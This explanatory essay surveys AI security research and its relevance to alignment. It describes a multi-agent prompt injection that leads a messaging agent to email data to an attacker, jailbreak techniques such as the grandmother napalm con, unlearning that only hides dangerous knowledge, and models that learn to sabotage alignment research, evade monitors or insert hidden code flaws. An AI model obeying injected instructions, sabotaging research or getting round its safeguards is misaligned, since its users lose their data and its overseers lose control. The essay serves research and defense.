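By 2026 other researchers were building on CaMeL and finding gaps in it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found one in systems where several agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the data from a database, another sends the message, and CaMeL protects all three. An attacker has hidden text in the database that gives an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the agent that fetches the data correctly treat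 this text as untrusted. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats requests as trusted, so the messaging agent's privileged model reads the attacker's instruction and follows it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. They tested CaMeL without its rules on where data may go. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the Slack example shows. The fix made agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models.

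*INFUSE* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for agents that run commands on a computer. A control based on CaMeL's principles didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, while a model trained to resist injections did better. The testers built their own simplified control and don't extend the result to CaMeL itself. Still, a company that adapts the idea to its own software could end up with just as little protection.

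Some people in the security industry now give much the same advice as the lab. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, urged companies to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Fogel added that crude limits can backfire. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed.

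### When a weak defense does harm

Glaze's makers and its critics agree that attackers can eventually get past the tool, but they disagree about what artists do in the meantime. A defense stops some attacks, but it may also encourage people to take more risks. If it stops a fraction r of attacks and its users expose themselves to a fraction g more attacks, total harm is multiplied by (1 − r)(1 + g). The defense reduces total harm if g is less than r/(1 − r).

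If Glaze stops 20% of forgeries, artists cancel the benefit by posting 25% more pictures. If it stops 90%, they would have to post ten times as many to cancel it. For pictures already online, the share of forgeries Glaze stops falls whenever someone invents a better attack.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides a little evidence about how artists behave. It surveyed 203 professional artists. Among 169 of them, 71% used Glaze, and some also posted less work or posted it at lower resolution. Most of the artists surveyed didn't trust AI companies to respect a website's request to leave its contents alone. Glaze doesn't seem to have made these artists careless. But Shan and Ben Zhao, who co-wrote the paper, also make Glaze, and the survey can't show what the same artists would have posted without it.

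The Glaze team could run an experiment to find out whether the tool changes how much artists post. Artists need an invitation to use the web version, so the team could send invitations in random order and compare how much artists post with and without it. Finding out how many forgeries Glaze stops would be harder, because that depends on what forgers do. Hönig and colleagues showed that noisy upscaling is easy, but nobody knows how many forgers use it.

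The company deploying an AI agent mostly decides how much risk to take. If it adds a filter without changing the agent's permissions, it has probably gained some protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues themselves recommend some precautions without guarantees, such as asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. But if the company lets the agent make payments because it now has a filter, it may be worse off than before, because many published defenses have failed against adaptive attacks. To find out, it would need to check which permissions it granted because of the filter and how much an attacker could do with them once the filter fails.

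## What security thinking offers alignment research, and where it stops

The attackers so far have been people, but alignment researchers also worry about harm that begins with the AI system itself, because it pursues goals nobody intended. Tramèr comes closest to this worry in his statement for the Future of Life Institute, where he gives two reasons to care about existential safety, meaning preventing AI from threatening civilization.

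Tramèr wants researchers to look for threats before they fully appear, because an AI system can go from nearly useless to widely usable in a very short time, which makes the next one hard to predict. He also considers such work useful now, since AI already contributes to harms such as misinformation and automated weapons. Learning to "stifle" AI systems might reduce those harms while preparing researchers for worse ones. He doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

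He then asks how anyone can test a system with superhuman abilities, since nobody knows the right answers. He also asks how outsiders can check a system for security flaws and misalignment, and whether AI systems can have security boundaries that allow some capabilities but not others. He adds that AI systems could perhaps keep other AI systems in check, but that this might only "kick the can down the road". He leaves these questions open in the statement, but his lab has worked on each of them.

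### Catching a mistake without knowing the answer

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed a way to find errors in answers that people can't grade. Suppose a model in 2023 gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Nobody could know then whether that was right. But a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the model had to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gave 40%, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, even though the tester couldn't tell which.

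The general method is to ask a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether its answers are related that way. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but passing the check proves very little about whether the answers are correct.

Chess programs already play far better than people, so the researchers tested one of the strongest, Leela Chess Zero. Leela rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the rating, but in about 0.05% of 400,000 tests it changed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move was played, its estimate fell to 0%. A search that deliberately looked for bad positions, as an attacker would, found up to nine times as many severe errors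 as random testing.

Language models did much worse. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave clearly incompatible probabilities for an event and its opposite 10.9% of the time. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the older GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the same person's criminal record worse.

Those models are long out of date, but the researchers' attempt to fix GPT-4 is still interesting. When they told it to consider the opposite question before answering, the first kind of error fell to 2.9%, but errors on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

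Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), again including Tramèr, ran into the same problem in a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured a model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will bet at those odds, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks, though other checks revealed little. But when the researchers used a program to adjust a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the adjusted forecasts did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

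Consistency is a useful measure as long as nobody trains a model to score well on it. A model with no knowledge of football can pass the World Cup check by answering 50% to every question.

A model that lies carefully could also pass the consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the checks might expose dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth, but they didn't test this. Beyond remarks like that one, Tramèr does not seem to have published a view on whether future models will deceive their developers, so anyone who applies the lab's results to scheming AI is drawing their own inference.

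### What outsiders need to see

In computer security, outsiders often find severe flaws that a system's makers missed. Tramèr expects the most dangerous AI systems to come from groups that work out of public view, so he wants designs that make outside inspection easier.

Some outside testing now exists. Before the leaderboard, according to FAR.AI, developers described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a new model only with its predecessor. But Timm and colleagues tested models by sending prompts and judging the answers, and the lab's work on unlearning shows how much such a test can miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for more rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

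Unlearning is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that even a successful jailbreak has nothing to extract. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), by Łucki, Wei and colleagues including Rando and Tramèr, tested whether the knowledge was gone. The original model correctly answered 64% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After the leading unlearning method, it scored 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained it briefly on ten harmless texts with no overlap with the removed material, and its score rose to 62%. Those texts couldn't have taught it the answers, so the knowledge must still have been there. A model simply trained to refuse recovered in much the same way.

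Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning mostly hides knowledge, and they report that Deeb and Roger independently found the same for three methods in 2024. The leading method's developers had claimed only to protect models whose inner workings an attacker can't reach, and had said that retraining undid the protection, so the result counts less against that method. The finding matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. Another method held up better but did more damage to the model's general abilities.

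Earlier tests based only on the model's answers had failed to recover most of this knowledge. An auditor who could see only the answers would have trouble telling a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that has it but doesn't show it.

### Boundaries, and models that watch models

CaMeL, which uses ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do, is the lab's best answer to the question about security boundaries. Schmidt Sciences is funding Tramèr to develop guardrails against prompt injection and a formal programming framework for them.

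CaMeL would help less against a model with bad goals of its own, because it relies on the privileged model to write a program that serves the user. A misaligned privileged model could write a harmful program without any outside attacker. CaMeL's rules about who may receive which data would still block some of the harm, but the model could misuse any action they allow.

A model that supervises another model can itself be fooled, a problem Tramèr hints at. FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the vulnerability of all current systems "poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals". If a developer rewards a model whenever a second model approves of its answers, training will favor whatever wins approval, including answers that exploit the second model's mistakes, even if nobody designed them to.

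In Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a 2025 podcast episode, Adam Gleave described experiments in which FAR.AI trained language models against lie detectors, which are other models that try to recognize deception. With the right setup, deception fell sharply. Larger models didn't seem harder to catch, though Gleave called that finding preliminary. The experiments suggest that supervision by AI can work in some conditions, but they don't resolve Tramèr's doubt about more capable systems.

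### Are jailbreaks evidence of misalignment?

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr, Tramèr and eight co-authors asked whether a model trained to be helpful and harmless stays that way when a user sends it the worst possible input.

The automated text attacks of the time mostly failed against a chatbot with this training. To find out whether the chatbot was robust or the attacks were bad, the researchers built test problems for which they had already found a working input by brute force. The better of two attacks solved only 11% of them, so its failure against the chatbot was almost no evidence that the chatbot was robust. The researchers then attacked models that also accept images, where an attacker can adjust each pixel gradually, as with the panda. These attacks always succeeded in making the models write abuse that they would normally refuse to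 write. The researchers predicted that better text attacks would work too, and GCG, published a month later, confirmed this.

The paper also mentions existential risk. The authors write that if some alignment researchers are right that advanced models must be aligned to avoid a catastrophe, an attack that makes such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". They don't say whether they agree.

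Rando treats jailbreaks as a test of developers' control over a model, and this view bears more directly on alignment. Refusing to help make a nerve agent is about as simple as a rule can be, and companies have tried hard to teach it. If they can't teach it reliably, it is hard to be confident that they have taught a model something subtler, such as honesty.

Carlini argued in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't start doing it by chance. This gives alignment researchers another good reason to test models with attackers, but the argument has two gaps. It assumes that the attacker would have found any failure, and Carlini's own 2023 paper showed that attackers can fail because their methods are weak. A model might also misbehave only when it sees convincing proof of some future event,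 which no tester can produce today.

Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't require first solving adversarial examples, security's hardest problem. After some nine thousand papers, the field still hadn't solved them for images. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give similar advice to people who work on jailbreaks.

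Rare failures matter more as models become more capable, because one failure in a million conversations could produce a working cyberattack rather than a rude poem. Early jailbreaks also often made the model less competent, which limited the harm they could do. Kristina Nikolić, Tramèr and others at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaking a model trained to refuse math questions could cut its accuracy by up to 92%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's episode on the leaderboard. More recent research at Anthropic found that this loss nearly disappears in newer models. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a jailbreak related to hacking, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

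*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that jailbreaks reveal something about a model's goals. Inner misalignment means that developers rewarded the right behavior, but the model learned a different rule that produces the same behavior in training. The post points out that no developer rewards a model for explaining how to make a nerve agent, and that models seem to know such requests are harmful. Yet people have got past refusals by translating a request into Zulu or putting it in a data file. On this view, the model learned to refuse requests that resemble the ones it saw in training, rather than to avoid helping people cause harm.

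One commenter replied that many jailbreaks are cons. In a well-known example, a user says their late grandmother used to recite a recipe for napalm as a lullaby. A model that answers out of sympathy is gullible, but its values may be fine, and the trick works only because the model has values to exploit. Another commenter objected that other jailbreaks are strings of gibberish, which don't persuade the model of anything. Nobody in the discussion knew which kind was more common.

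Even a jailbreak that works by adding gibberish to a prompt is weak evidence that a model has bad goals. Adding static to a picture of a panda can make an image classifier label it a gibbon in a similar way, and few people would say that the classifier wants anything. Jailbreaks do show that developers can't yet make a model follow a simple rule on every input, which undercuts the claim that alignment will be easy. They are much weaker evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to trick it.

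### Failures with no attacker

A model may resist every jailbreak and still be misaligned, or fail under attack and still serve ordinary users well. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists robustness and alignment as separate problems. Rando and Paleka, along with David Krueger of the University of Cambridge and many others, coauthored *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which lists 18 open problems, some of them social.

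Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, described controlled experiments in which models trained in real coding environments learned to sabotage alignment research. A jailbreak filter can't catch this because nobody sent a malicious input, but a consistency check might. A task's stated purpose shouldn't change how well a model does it, so a developer could give the model matched tasks, describe only some of them as safety research, and compare the results.

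Most defenses that companies use are built to stop attackers. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes two systems that look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, and notes that neither deals with a model that learns to evade them during training.

### When the model is the attacker

Gleave thinks several imperfect safeguards may be enough, even against a model working against its developer. In the 2025 episode, Gleave imagined an AI system that tries to insert a hidden flaw into a company's code. It remembers nothing from earlier sessions, can't coordinate with other copies, and has one chance. It has to get past every safeguard at once, which is very hard if the safeguards fail independently.

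Safeguards can reveal which layer blocked an attack. Gleave compared this to a lock that reveals which digits of a PIN are wrong. A 12-digit PIN has a trillion possible values, but with that information a thief needs at most 120 guesses. FAR.AI found that when an input filter blocked a message, the system could reply immediately, which showed the attacker which layer to work on.

Against a model like this, the developer has the advantage that human attackers usually have. The developer can study the finished model for as long as they like, rerun it from slightly different starting points, and check whether separate copies give the same account of what they did. Much of that advantage disappears if a company lets thousands of agents run with little supervision, a setup Gleave considers much harder to secure.

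Gleave also accepts that today's safeguards are far from independent, since companies often build several of them from the same model. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the safeguards will all fail together once models are clever enough to wait until they are confident of winning. Gleave replied that developers should get a warning first, because they can train a model to attack its own safeguards and see how well it does. This would show what the model can do, though Gleave conceded that it might not show whether the model was honest or scheming.

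Human attackers have had mixed success. In 2025 Gleave reported universal jailbreaks of leading models within a week of testing, but two models on the 2026 leaderboard withstood attack. Neither result involved a model trying to defeat its own safeguards, so Gleave's optimism about that case depends mostly on whether developers keep the safeguards independent and give the model few chances to defeat them.
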